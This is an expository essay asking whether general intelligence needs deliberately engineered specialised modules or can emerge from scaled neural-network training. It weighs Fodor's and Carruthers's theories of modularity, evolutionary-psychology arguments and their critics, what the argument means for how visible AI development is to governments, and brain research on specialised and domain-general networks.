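# Does general intelligence require a deliberate modular engineering project, or does it emerge from scale?

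## The question, and what counts as a module

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks a system has not been specifically prepared for. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about where this competence comes from. Some think it takes a large collection of specialised parts, each good at one kind of problem. Others think a single general way of learning can produce it, provided the learner is big enough and has enough experience. The dispute began over the human mind, but it now also bears on whether a generally capable, and so possibly dangerous, AI could appear without anyone planning it or noticing it in time.

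The definition of general intelligence above is deliberately minimal. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) writes it as an average. Let f(t) be a model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q give the probability of meeting each task. The model's generality is the expected value of f(t) over Q. This formula doesn't assume an inner quantity called "intelligence" that causes the scores. The paper points out that an average hides which tasks a model fails, so two models can have the same mean even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But the definition is still very useful, because people who deny that "general intelligence" names a single thing can use it to argue about whether a machine has breadth.

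### The argument for a designed project, and its rival

In 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. He knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and thought the concept barely coherent. He expected AI to develop like any other technology, in increments that engineers test before use.

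Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, had already made the engineering half of the case. John Tooby was a founder of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. His "iron law" holds that whatever makes a program good at one kind of problem makes it bad at other kinds. If so, there is no master algorithm to find, and adding transistors will not produce one. The solution is to combine many specialized programs, or "idiot savants", but this is hard. The system has to identify which problems each program helps with and which it makes worse. The programs also store information in different forms, so they need common formats and translation between them.

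Neither man spelled out the whole chain from the nature of mind to the governance of AI. Joined up and carried through to a conclusion about policy, the reasoning has four steps:

1. General intelligence needs many specialised parts.
2. People must design those parts and fit them together.
3. Doing so takes a large, coordinated project.
4. Outsiders can see such a project in time to govern it.

These steps are only loosely connected. Someone can believe that a mind needs specialised parts and deny that anyone has to design them, and the people working on a large project can still keep its secrets.

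Pinker described each AI system of his day as having little ability to leap to problems outside its assigned task, a description that is now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes leading systems that pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer PhD-level science questions. This weakens his forecast but doesn't refute the first step of his argument, since those systems might contain many specialised parts.

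The rival argument starts from how developers make such systems. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called parameters or weights, start out random, so at first the output is noise. To train a language model, developers feed it text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next piece of a word). The error is large when the word that actually came next had a low probability. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, then moves every parameter a small step that way. This method, called gradient descent, changes a parameter w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat the step over an enormous body of text for weeks or months, a stage called pre-training. Later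 they add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the program adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct.

No one writes a separate part of the network for grammar or arithmetic. The network learns whatever features it uses from the data. Proponents of scale argue that predicting text well requires grammar, facts, arithmetic and some understanding of what people want, so training a network to predict text, with enough data and computation, should produce whatever specialised parts the task requires. Broad ability, including dangerous ability, could then emerge without anyone planning it. Scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow, have encouraged developers to invest in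 this approach.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) is six operations per parameter per piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion pieces therefore uses about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a law firm's summary of the same expert report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete 10^26, while 30,000 such chips at full speed would need about 39 days.

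The scale route may also require a large and visible project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper on regulating AI through its hardware, argues that nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. So even if Pinker and Tooby are wrong about how intelligence works, governments could still anticipate general intelligence by looking for data centres instead of teams of module designers.

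Developers can partly get around this. They can now spread training across several sites, or use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs the stronger model to exist first, so it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

### Three meanings of "module"

Whether general intelligence needs modules depends a great deal on what one is willing to call a module. The strictest sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine features by which Fodor recognised one:

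- Domain specificity: it handles one narrow class of inputs, such as faces or sentences.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whether the person likes it or not. English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise.
- Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps never reach consciousness.
- Fast processing: it finishes within about half a second.
- Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
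- Shallow outputs: it delivers cheap, everyday results ("dog") and no theoretical ones ("proton").
- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
- Characteristic breakdowns: damage to it causes a specific loss, such as the inability to recognise faces.
- Characteristic development: it matures at a set pace and in a set order.

A Fodor-module has most of these to a fair degree, and encapsulation matters most. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, and the lines look unequal. Measure them with a ruler and they still look unequal. The viewer now knows the truth, but the knowledge sits somewhere that the visual system cannot consult. (Susceptibility to the illusion does vary. Adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari are nearly immune. That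 suggests that experience shapes the system as it develops, which is a different matter from a belief reaching into it while it works.)

Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this but that reasoning did not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know may turn out to be relevant; botany could in principle bear on astronomy. A system that can draw on everything is not encapsulated. This makes the first of the four steps harder to defend if "specialised parts" means Fodor-modules, because on Fodor's account the faculties that make people *generally* intelligent are not made of such modules.

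Massive modularity is the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason, plan and decide. Its defenders therefore use a weaker notion of a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has defended the thesis at greatest length, concedes that it would not be remotely plausible about Fodor-modules. A Fodor-module can use *no* information from outside itself, but Carruthers requires only that a module cannot use *all* of it. He also drops most of the other features and keeps only two, that damage can disable a module separately and that the rest of the mind cannot inspect its inner workings.

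The loosest notion of a module requires only functional specialisation, meaning that different parts contribute to different kinds of task. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban accept this notion in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), which recounts how evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modules from perception to judgement and decision making. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby go further in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* (2007) and call it the original sense of the word. They say the word came from AI, where it meant a program organised to perform a particular function, and that Fodor caused confusion by attaching an eccentric list of criteria to it.

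The McGurk effect shows how whether a system counts as a module can depend on the definition. People who watch a video of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da", so the system that hears speech is evidently using information from the eyes. If we treat that system as part of hearing, it fails Fodor's test, because it draws on information from outside itself. It can pass Carruthers's test, because a system can use lip movements without using everything the listener knows. It easily passes Barrett and Kurzban's, because it does one job. Fodor could reply that this is a single speech system fed by both ears and eyes, which would make lip movements ordinary input and the system encapsulated after all. This freedom to redraw boundaries is an even bigger problem with a trained neural network, because its parts aren't labelled.

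For machines, the most useful sense of "module" is the middle one, a part that does a particular job and that researchers can damage, change or remove with little effect on the other parts. They can test for this by switching parts off. A looser sense, which requires only that parts specialise, makes the first step of the argument easy to accept but gives almost no support to the second, because parts can have different jobs whether or not anyone assigned them.

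### Built in or grown

Whether a system has modules is a separate question from how they originated. Béna (2026), in *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, distinguishes imposed modularity, which the designer builds in before training, from emergent modularity, which forms on its own during training or evolution. He accordingly sorts AI researchers into "Architects", who take modularity as a premise, and "Emergentists", who look for the conditions under which it arises. Combining his distinction with the question of whether a system is modular at all gives four cases.

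| | Imposed | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | A mixture-of-experts model: designers build many sub-networks ("experts") and a router, which learns to send each piece of text to a few of them | Induction heads: small circuits that form inside language models and continue a pattern from earlier in the text |
| **Not modular** | A dense model before training: the design uses every parameter on every input and gives no part a job of its own | Human belief-formation as Fodor saw it: a product of evolution, open to anything the person knows |

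A system can move from one cell to another. A dense model starts in the bottom left, and if induction heads form during training, part of it has moved to the top right. The second step of the argument is in effect a prediction that no generally capable machine will get its modules by forming them during training.

The obvious objection to the bet is that nobody designed the human mind. Tooby and his colleagues answer that natural selection did the engineers' work. As Ermer and colleagues describe, it tested alternative designs on millions of individuals over thousands of generations and kept those that succeeded. The second step then needs to be that specialised parts require either a designer or a process that evaluates designs persistently enough to replace one. Gradient descent is at least a candidate for such a process, since it repeatedly adjusts every parameter according to its effect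 on the error. Tooby would reply that evolution selected whole bundles of programs by how well they controlled action, which is a richer test than predicting the next word. Only evidence from trained networks can settle whether next-word prediction is enough, or becomes enough once developers add reinforcement learning on real tasks.

Researchers still argue for building modules by hand. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem that no single set of built-in assumptions can make a universal problem solver, so designers should build problem-specific modules instead of monolithic systems. The theorem gives this argument less support than it seems to, because it averages over all possible problems, including ones with no regularity, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure that one learner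 can exploit.

His other argument is that current language models waste data and energy. They train on tens of trillions of pieces of text, which would take a person 5,000 to 50,000 years to read. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, consumed an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in its first 18 years. Good modules might reduce these amounts, but that would only make building modules by hand more efficient, and the four-step argument requires it to be the only route to general intelligence. Salatiello himself lists induction heads as modularity that emerged, so his review supports the first step more than the second.

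### Two senses of "unplanned"

People who warn that general AI could arrive unplanned may mean either of two things. One is that a planned project produces an ability that nobody aimed at. This already happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", and that tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in the world. In such cases, the project is no secret and its staff intend to make a more capable model, but they do not expect the particular ability.

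The other possibility is a general system that no project set out to build. Many narrower AI agents with different owners might pass work among themselves until the network could do what none of them could do alone, an outcome known as patchwork AGI. Surprises in training runs are not evidence for this, because somebody planned every one of those runs. Pinker's remark that he knew of no AGI projects isn't evidence either, since DeepMind and OpenAI had already said they aimed to build AGI when he wrote. The two possibilities also create different problems for regulators. When a model shows an unforeseen ability, a regulator can find the developer but may not know what to test for, whereas with patchwork AGI there might be no developer to find.

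## Arguments that the mind is made of many modules, and the replies

The four-step argument starts with the claim that general intelligence needs many specialised parts, which was first made about people. No one has a complete account of human thought to check it against, so philosophers and psychologists have mostly argued from what evolution could have produced and what a brain could compute. These arguments apply to AI only if their premises also hold for machines, and several of the premises don't.

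### Fodor's case against central modules

Fodor divided the mind into input systems, which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world, and central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out his argument about central systems roughly like this:

1. Central systems decide what a person believes.
2. Anything a person knows may bear on a belief, and how well supported the belief is depends on the person's beliefs as a whole.
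3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot do work of that kind.
4. Modules are informationally encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modules.

Premise 2 contains two ideas. Fodor called belief formation "isotropic" because evidence for or against a belief can come from any subject. For example, nineteenth-century physicists' estimates of the Sun's age seemed to leave natural selection too little time to work, so a calculation about heat became evidence against a theory in biology. Fodor also called belief formation "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because simplicity and fit with existing beliefs are properties of the whole set of beliefs. Examining a new belief alone therefore can't show whether it makes the set simpler.

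The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers objects that Fodor's examples come from the history of science, which is a poor model of ordinary thinking because science is social and has a great deal of outside support. The objection is fair, but it does little to undermine Fodor's argument. Fodor needs only the weaker claim that everyday thinking draws on a wide range of knowledge, and it plainly does. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a friend may consider the friend's job, his divorce and what he did with the last loan.

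Carruthers's other reply relies on his weaker notion of encapsulation, which lets a module use some outside information but not all of it. Premise 3 is then false, because a system could consult a great deal of what a person knows and still count as encapsulated. But this changes what "module" means. The encyclopedia concludes that central systems might be modular in some way Fodor didn't intend, and that his argument about Fodor-modules still stands. Modules that can consult much of the rest of the mind also do less to explain why brain damage sometimes removes a single ability.

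An example from Carruthers (2004), *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, shows that the weaker notion of a module has some content. He imagines a simple decision-making system in an animal's head. It takes the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get water". It then checks whether the animal knows how to do the thing and whether present circumstances allow it. If so, the animal acts. If not, the system looks for something that would make the action possible, and if it finds nothing after a fixed number of links, it moves on to the next desire. Any belief might serve as input, since almost anything could lead to water, but the system can do very little with it. It cannot even join two beliefs with "and". Carruthers counts the system as a module because its processing is so limited, and he admits that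 human practical reasoning is nothing like it.

### The argument from design

Carruthers gave his fullest defence of massive modularity in a 2006 book, *The Architecture of the Mind*. The argument he states most explicitly there concerns how complex things evolve:

1. Biological systems are designed systems, built up in small steps. (The "designer" is natural selection.)
2. Complex systems of this kind need to consist of parts that can change separately.
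3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind probably consists of modules throughout.

The argument for premise 2 is that if every change to one part disturbed all the others, nearly every mutation would be harmful and selection could not improve anything. Carruthers argues in an earlier chapter that just as we don't expect one organ to do the work of both heart and liver, we shouldn't expect one mechanism to both estimate numbers and work out what other people are thinking.

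The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie (2004), in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, reply that many traits cannot change separately. Skin colour can evolve with little effect on the rest of the body, but the number of lungs cannot, because the genes behind it also govern the body's left-right symmetry. They cite evidence that the brain is more like the lungs. Across species, brain structures grow and shrink together in predictable proportions, which suggests that selection may not be able to enlarge the region for one skill without enlarging others.

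They also doubt that evolution works by adding a new part for each new job. Feathers first kept animals warm and were only later used for flight. The genes that control a chicken's legs also control its wings. Carruthers accepts much of this. He expects modules to be clumsy assemblies of older parts, and he allows that they can share parts. But two modules that share a part cannot change fully independently, so sharing parts weakens premise 2.

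Another philosopher, Robert Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, tests the argument by describing the mind as a complex *physical* system. Physical systems in general are not designed, so complexity alone does not support the conclusion, and the argument depends on the appeal to design. He also notes a version about *computational* systems. That version bears directly on AI, and it is weaker than the biological one. Mutations are blind, and selection acts only on their results, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once in a direction that reduces the error, so it can improve interdependent parts together. Separable parts still have some value, since training a network on new material can damage its old skills, but the claim that a complex system *must* have them loses its main support.

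### Do specialists beat a general solver?

Leda Cosmides, Tooby's long-standing collaborator, and Tooby himself argue from the problems that human ancestors faced:

1. The human mind is a product of natural selection.
2. To survive and reproduce, human ancestors had to solve recurring problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates.
3. Modules solve such problems faster, more efficiently and more reliably than non-modular systems, so selection would have favoured them.
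4. So the human mind probably consists of modules throughout.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which they support in four ways. The engineering argument is that different problems rarely have the same best solution, which is the idea behind Tooby's iron law. The error argument is that a learner has to know when it has gone wrong, and what counts as going wrong differs between domains. Foragers find out within hours whether they have succeeded, but nobody lives long enough to count the descendants that measure success at choosing a mate. Carruthers gives the example of species where status strongly affects how many offspring a male has. Evolutionary theory predicts that high-status mothers in these species should favour sons and low-status mothers daughters, and he cites some evidence of this in human parents. If this preference is real, no mother could have learned it from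 experience, because the benefit only appears in the number of grandchildren.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from scratch, so they must start with built-in assumptions about language. Cosmides and Tooby extend this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to other domains. Finally, they argue that a general solver with no hints about what is relevant faces a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far too fast to check.

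Fodor rejected all four arguments, and defenders of massive modularity think he dismissed them too easily. The arguments do have force against a learner that starts with no assumptions at all, but they don't show that the assumptions have to come packaged in modules. The philosopher Richard Samuels proposed an alternative he calls the library model, in which a few general reasoning procedures draw on a store of specialised information or programs, much as one cook can make fifty dishes from fifty recipes. The engineering argument shows that different tasks need different information or programs, but not that each task needs its own reasoning mechanism.

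Woodward and Cowie add that the built-in assumptions can be modest. Newborns tend to look at anything roughly face-shaped, and they seem to enjoy looking at faces. Together these tendencies give a child so much practice with faces that the brain may gradually build something that behaves like a face-recognition module, though neither tendency is such a module itself. Evolution may also have favored flexibility. There is evidence that early humans lived through unstable climates and changing social conditions, in which an animal that could learn quickly had an advantage over one with fixed solutions to old problems.

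Two of the four arguments are much weaker when applied to AI. A language model doesn't need a separate standard of success for each domain, because developers give it a measure of error that, during pre-training, is the same for every subject. It also doesn't face a poverty of the stimulus, since it trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of years, and it learns grammar from this text without a built-in grammar module. Children hear far less language, so Chomsky may still be right about them. But the language model's example suggests that built-in assumptions are a way of learning from little evidence, and that a developer with a lot of evidence can do without many of them.

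### The argument from animals

Carruthers spends about a hundred pages of his book on animal minds without stating the argument in one place. Wilson reconstructs it:

1. The minds of animals consist of modules throughout.
2. The human mind grew out of animal minds by a series of small additions.
3. So the human mind consists of modules throughout as well.

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from animal navigation. A desert ant uses the sun to keep track of its direction and distance from the nest as it wanders, and can then walk home in a straight line. This calculation is very different from anything involved in learning a song. But Wilson points out that, apart from this work on navigation, the researchers Carruthers draws on had mostly not presented their findings as evidence for modules in any strong sense. For example, they had found that animals have several kinds of memory, which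 shows that animal minds have parts but gives little evidence of how isolated those parts are.

Even if premise 1 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Wilson grants that a single small step would not turn a massively modular mind into something else, but a long series of small steps could, just as a lineage can lose its legs or eyes. At least five million years of evolution separate humans from any other living animal, and the dispute is over whether that evolution made the human mind more or less modular.

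### The argument from tractability

Carruthers's remaining argument is about what any physical system could compute. It matters more for AI than his other arguments because it isn't specific to biology.

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Its computations must be tractable, that is, feasible with the time and energy a person has.
3. A computation is tractable only if the system doing it has no access to at least some of the information in the mind.
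4. So the mind consists entirely of systems with limited access.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

The danger behind premise 3 is real. Suppose a system tried to check whether 100 beliefs are consistent by trying every combination of true and false. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A chip that checked 10^15 of them per second would need about 40 million years.

Samuels replies that a system can have access to everything without looking at everything. A reader can consult any entry in a million-entry dictionary, but can find a given word in about 20 looks by opening the dictionary in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the word, and repeating this with what remains. So tractability requires selective search, which is a weaker condition than encapsulation. The last step of the argument is also shaky, because even if all modules have limited access,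 it doesn't follow that everything with limited access is a module.

Fodor agreed that nobody knew how to compute an unrestricted process, but he still believed central thought was unrestricted, so he concluded that a computational psychology of it had poor prospects. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001), reads Fodor's newer arguments as favouring massive modularity on the whole.

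Woodward and Cowie think the problem of relevance counts *against* massive modularity. A decision about whether to cooperate with somebody can depend on a huge variety of facts, and evolution could not have specified them all in advance. If each module receives only some of these facts, something else has to judge which modules' outputs matter, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. A system that can do all this is equivalent to Fodor's central system, and it faces the same explosion of possibilities that modules were supposed to prevent.

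Carruthers proposes that the language faculty combines the modules' outputs. It must already receive information from every other module, or people could not talk about that information. Some experiments support him. Experimenters show a rat where food is in a rectangular box, disorient the rat and put it back. It then searches equally often in the correct corner and in the diagonally opposite one, which has the same shape (a long wall on the left, say, and a short one on the right). It does this even when a strong scent or pattern on one wall distinguishes the two corners. Children under six or seven make the same mistake in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally use the colour, but they also make the mistake when they have to repeat speech aloud as they hear it, which ties up their language faculty. Copying a complicated rhythm does not have this effect.

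This is good evidence that language helps people combine the shape of a room with the colour of a wall, but much weaker evidence that language can pick out the relevant facts from everything a person knows. Clark Barrett has suggested a different mechanism, modelled on enzymes. Each module posts its outputs to a shared workspace and responds only to the items there that fit it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. Nothing then has to send information to the right module. But when several modules respond at once and disagree, something still has to resolve the disagreement.

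In 2004 Carruthers could fairly say that opponents of massive modularity had no better alternative. He wrote that neural networks had succeeded mostly at pattern recognition, and that nearly everyone in AI assumed modularity. Neither is true any more, since the systems that now write software and pass professional exams are neural networks that learned most of their skills through one general training process. These systems don't refute the argument from tractability, because they may have formed modules during training. But defenders of massive modularity can no longer say that there is no other known way to build a broadly capable system.

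### The charge that the thesis is empty

The encyclopedia concludes that compelling general arguments for massive modularity are "hard to come by". One way to rescue the thesis is to loosen the definition of a module. *Modularity in Cognition*, by Barrett and Kurzban, does this by defining modules by their functional specialisation. On this view, a module might have access to information from all over the mind and still be specialised, because it can process only information in a certain form. For example, a system for judging how often things happen might respond only to information that arrives as frequencies. Barrett and Kurzban conclude that it isn't useful to ask whether a system is modular, and would rather ask what it computes.

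Critics complain that this leaves very little to disagree with. Wilson warns that Carruthers comes close to defending modularity in name only, since hardly anyone denies that the mind has components. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) report that some critics call the functional definition a "banal" claim that would apply to everything. They think the two sides are discussing different things, because one is describing what parts of the mind do and the other is describing which parts escape the control of a central agent. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland disagrees. He argues that most defenders of massive modularity also make a substantive claim that people can dispute, which is that each module must handle one particular domain.

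Woodward and Cowie's version of the complaint seems the most damaging. They accuse evolutionary psychologists of finding evidence for modules in a "thin" sense and then writing as if they had found modules in a "thick" one. For example, Cosmides and Tooby asked people to work out which cases might break an if-then rule. People reason differently, and in some respects more reliably, when the rule is about a social bargain that somebody could cheat on. Cosmides and Tooby took this as evidence of a cheater-detection module. The experiment directly shows a difference in performance, but it doesn't show that a separate mechanism produces the difference, that this mechanism is encapsulated, or that it evolved on its own.

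Step 1 of the argument about AI is easy to accept in the thin sense, and the argument can then shift to the thick sense in the same way. Tooby's worry that the parts would need translation between their different formats applies only to thick modules. Parts that developed together inside one network may already share a format.

### From minds to machines

If massive modularity is true in some fairly strong sense, then the human mind is a massively modular system that nobody designed, because evolution had no planner. That would support step 1 of the four-step argument, at least for minds like ours, but not step 2. The forum post *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes further and rejects the evolved-modularity view, describing the brain instead as a general learning system. It says the two views lead to very different predictions about how AGI will arrive.

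A mind could also acquire its modules by learning. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children begin with general learning abilities and a few biases of attention, and that their skills become module-like through practice, as a grandmaster's skill at chess does. Carruthers rejects this because children develop on similar schedules despite large differences in culture, experience and general intelligence. That may be a good objection to Karmiloff-Smith's account of children, but it has no bearing on AI, since a developer who wants a capable system doesn't care whether its modules were built in or learned.

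The best reply in defence of step 2 is that natural selection carried out an enormous search, which produced the starting assumptions that let a child learn so much from so little. Engineers cannot repeat that search, so they may have to replace it with design. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Fodor's work. It accepts that a mind need not be made of neurons, but holds that some mental functions need specialised kinds of processing, which must be built into the architecture before training. Fodor is an odd authority for this because, although he thought perceptual modules are largely innate, he was describing how people develop, and he denied that general reasoning is modular at all.

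How much engineers would have to replace depends on how much evolution built in. Woodward and Cowie, using the estimates of their day, put the number of human genes at 30,000 to 70,000 and the number of connections in the brain at about 10^14, which is more than a billion connections per gene. They consider this suggestive rather than decisive, because genes switch one another on and off in a vast number of combinations. Carruthers instead thinks that people mostly inherit *learning mechanisms*, which take far fewer instructions to build than finished knowledge would. If he is right, evolution's contribution was fairly compact, and engineers would need good ways of learning more than they would need thousands of hand-made parts. But he also thinks there are many such mechanisms, each suited to a different domain, so his view doesn't fully refute step 2.

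The reply also doesn't account for where training data comes from. Language models learn from text by people who already have whatever evolution gave them. A model doesn't have to rediscover that people have beliefs and desires, because nearly every novel depends on it. So models can get some of the results of evolution's search from what people have written. Skills that people seldom put into words, such as keeping one's balance on ice, may be harder to get this way, and the case for design is probably stronger there.

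### Are neural networks Fodor-modules?

The philosophical paper *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI* applies the distinction between kinds of module to AI directly. It contrasts "F-modules", which are Fodor's, with "M-modules", the kind that massive modularity involves, which specialise in a domain but are generally not encapsulated and can share parts. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, gives its argument in nine steps, which come down to four:

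1. The human mind either consists of M-modules throughout or is not massively modular at all. In neither case is it an F-module.
2. Current neural networks are F-modules.
3. So a machine made of one such network, or of several, has a radically different architecture from the human mind.
4. So we should not expect such a machine to achieve strong AI, meaning general intelligence at the human level.

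According to OwnYourAI, the paper applies premise 2 even to transformers (the design behind most language models) and to mixture-of-experts models. A trained network computes a fixed function for its task, using only its input and its own parameters. A mixture-of-experts model selects which experts to use, but each expert is still encapsulated, and all of them serve a single objective. On this account, the human mind is different because its central systems can draw on anything and many brain regions serve several functions.

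This is nearly the reverse of Tooby's complaint that a single general program would lack the specialised parts intelligence needs. According to this paper, neural networks are too much like one of those parts. Nor does this support step 1 of the four-step argument, because the paper's first premise allows that the human mind may not be massively modular.

Premise 2 is weak. Fodor calls a part of the mind encapsulated when it cannot use what the mind stores elsewhere. A network that is the whole system can't be encapsulated in this sense, because the system stores nothing outside it. A human brain also works only from its present input and what it has stored, so if that were enough for encapsulation, the entire brain would be an F-module, which contradicts the paper's first premise.

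Giving a language model outside sources doesn't help, because it raises a problem that Woodward and Cowie had already found in the brain. Attention changes the activity of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, so V1 seems not to be encapsulated. Carruthers suggested to them that attention is just another input to V1. They replied that if any outside influence can count as an input, calling a system encapsulated is meaningless. The same problem arises when a language model looks up a document in the middle of a task. If the document counts as just another input, encapsulation becomes trivially true.

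The claim that each network is specific to one domain has a similar weakness. OwnYourAI's example, a transformer trained for machine translation, is narrow, but a single leading model can translate, write software and answer questions in law and medicine. Describing its domain as "predicting text" doesn't show that it is narrow, since the human domain could equally be described as "deciding what to do next". Such a model also fails Fodor's test of shallow outputs, since it can write at length about protons and other theoretical matters.

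Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion follows only if general intelligence requires an architecture like the human one. People who favour scale deny this, and the argument as OwnYourAI presents it doesn't defend it. A difference in architecture would matter if it prevented networks from combining knowledge from different domains. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the parts inside a network and how they share information.

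In one such study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found, according to a short summary of their work, that language models form a privileged internal format, the J-space, without anyone building it in. They compare it to the "global workspace" of cognitive science, a small central hub that makes information from specialised processors available for report and deliberate reasoning. The J-space wouldn't satisfy Fodor's description of central thought, because a hub with limited capacity is not the same as a system that can draw on everything it knows. But if the finding is right, a trained language model looks less like one of Fodor's modules than a crude version of the whole mind he described, with specialised processes around a common centre.

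## What brain research shows about specialised and general systems

Brain research can test some of the premises that philosophers argued over, mainly by two methods. Neurologists study people with brain damage and record which abilities they lose and which they keep. Neuroscientists scan healthy people with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of how active each area is. Studies of brain damage can show that a region is necessary for an ability, but a stroke or tumour rarely destroys exactly one region. fMRI covers the whole brain, but a region can be active during a task without being needed for it.

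### Abilities that people lose separately

Some cognitive losses are narrow. People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces, people with akinetopsia cannot see motion, and people with agrammatism lose complex syntax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of these deficits has occurred in people whose cognition was otherwise normal. Neurologists give most weight to double dissociations, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. If only the first kind of patient existed, the loss might just mean that A is the harder task.

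Language is one of the best-studied cases. A set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds to both spoken and written language. Studies cited in *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* found that these areas do not respond to mathematical expressions or computer code, and that damage to them impairs language without causing other deficits. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* notes that people with agrammatism can still work out cause and effect from pictures. This is some evidence against Carruthers's proposal that the language faculty combines the outputs of the other modules, although these patients still have some language.

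However, *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* concludes that reasoning is tightly coupled to language. In brain scans of native users of Japanese Sign Language, illustrated reasoning puzzles activated language areas in the left frontal lobe. But this doesn't show that solving the puzzles requires those areas. The areas also lie close to others that respond to almost any hard task, so a scan can easily confuse the two.

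Evidence from stroke patients suggests that language and executive control (roughly, directing one's own attention and actions) are only partly separate in the brain. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* reduced patients' test scores to four underlying factors. One covered language and general performance and was associated mainly with damage to the left side of the brain. Another covered executive control and visual construction and was associated with damage to the right side. The other two mixed language with executive control.

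Reasoning about what other people believe or want has its own set of brain regions, including the area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. These regions respond more to social inferences than to mechanical ones, for example. They partly overlap with regions that process meaning, and *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* gives two possible reasons: understanding other minds may depend on processing meaning, or some of the stories researchers used to study meaning may have been about people.

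The case for a separate intuitive-physics network is weaker. Some frontal and parietal regions respond more when people predict which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the blocks' colours. But these regions overlap with a network that is active during many other kinds of problem-solving.

### A network for hard problems

Neuroscientists call it the multiple demand network, and it is the strongest candidate for a general system in the brain. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it in 449 people using three comparisons:

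- remembering whether a picture matches the one shown two pictures earlier, against spotting a fixed target;
- hard against easy reasoning about shapes and textures;
- doing arithmetic against listening to stories.

Assem and colleagues divided each hemisphere into 180 areas. Ten of these formed a core that was strongly active in all three task comparisons, with another 17 around it. The areas responded somewhat more strongly to some tasks than to others, but worked together on all of them. The researchers propose that this network selects the pieces of a task from other brain systems and assembles them in the right order and roles.

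Fodor did not expect such a network, because he thought that central thought, which can draw on everything a person knows, would have no distinct place in the brain. The network also counts against the view that the brain contains only narrowly specialised systems, since the same areas help with arithmetic, memory and reasoning.

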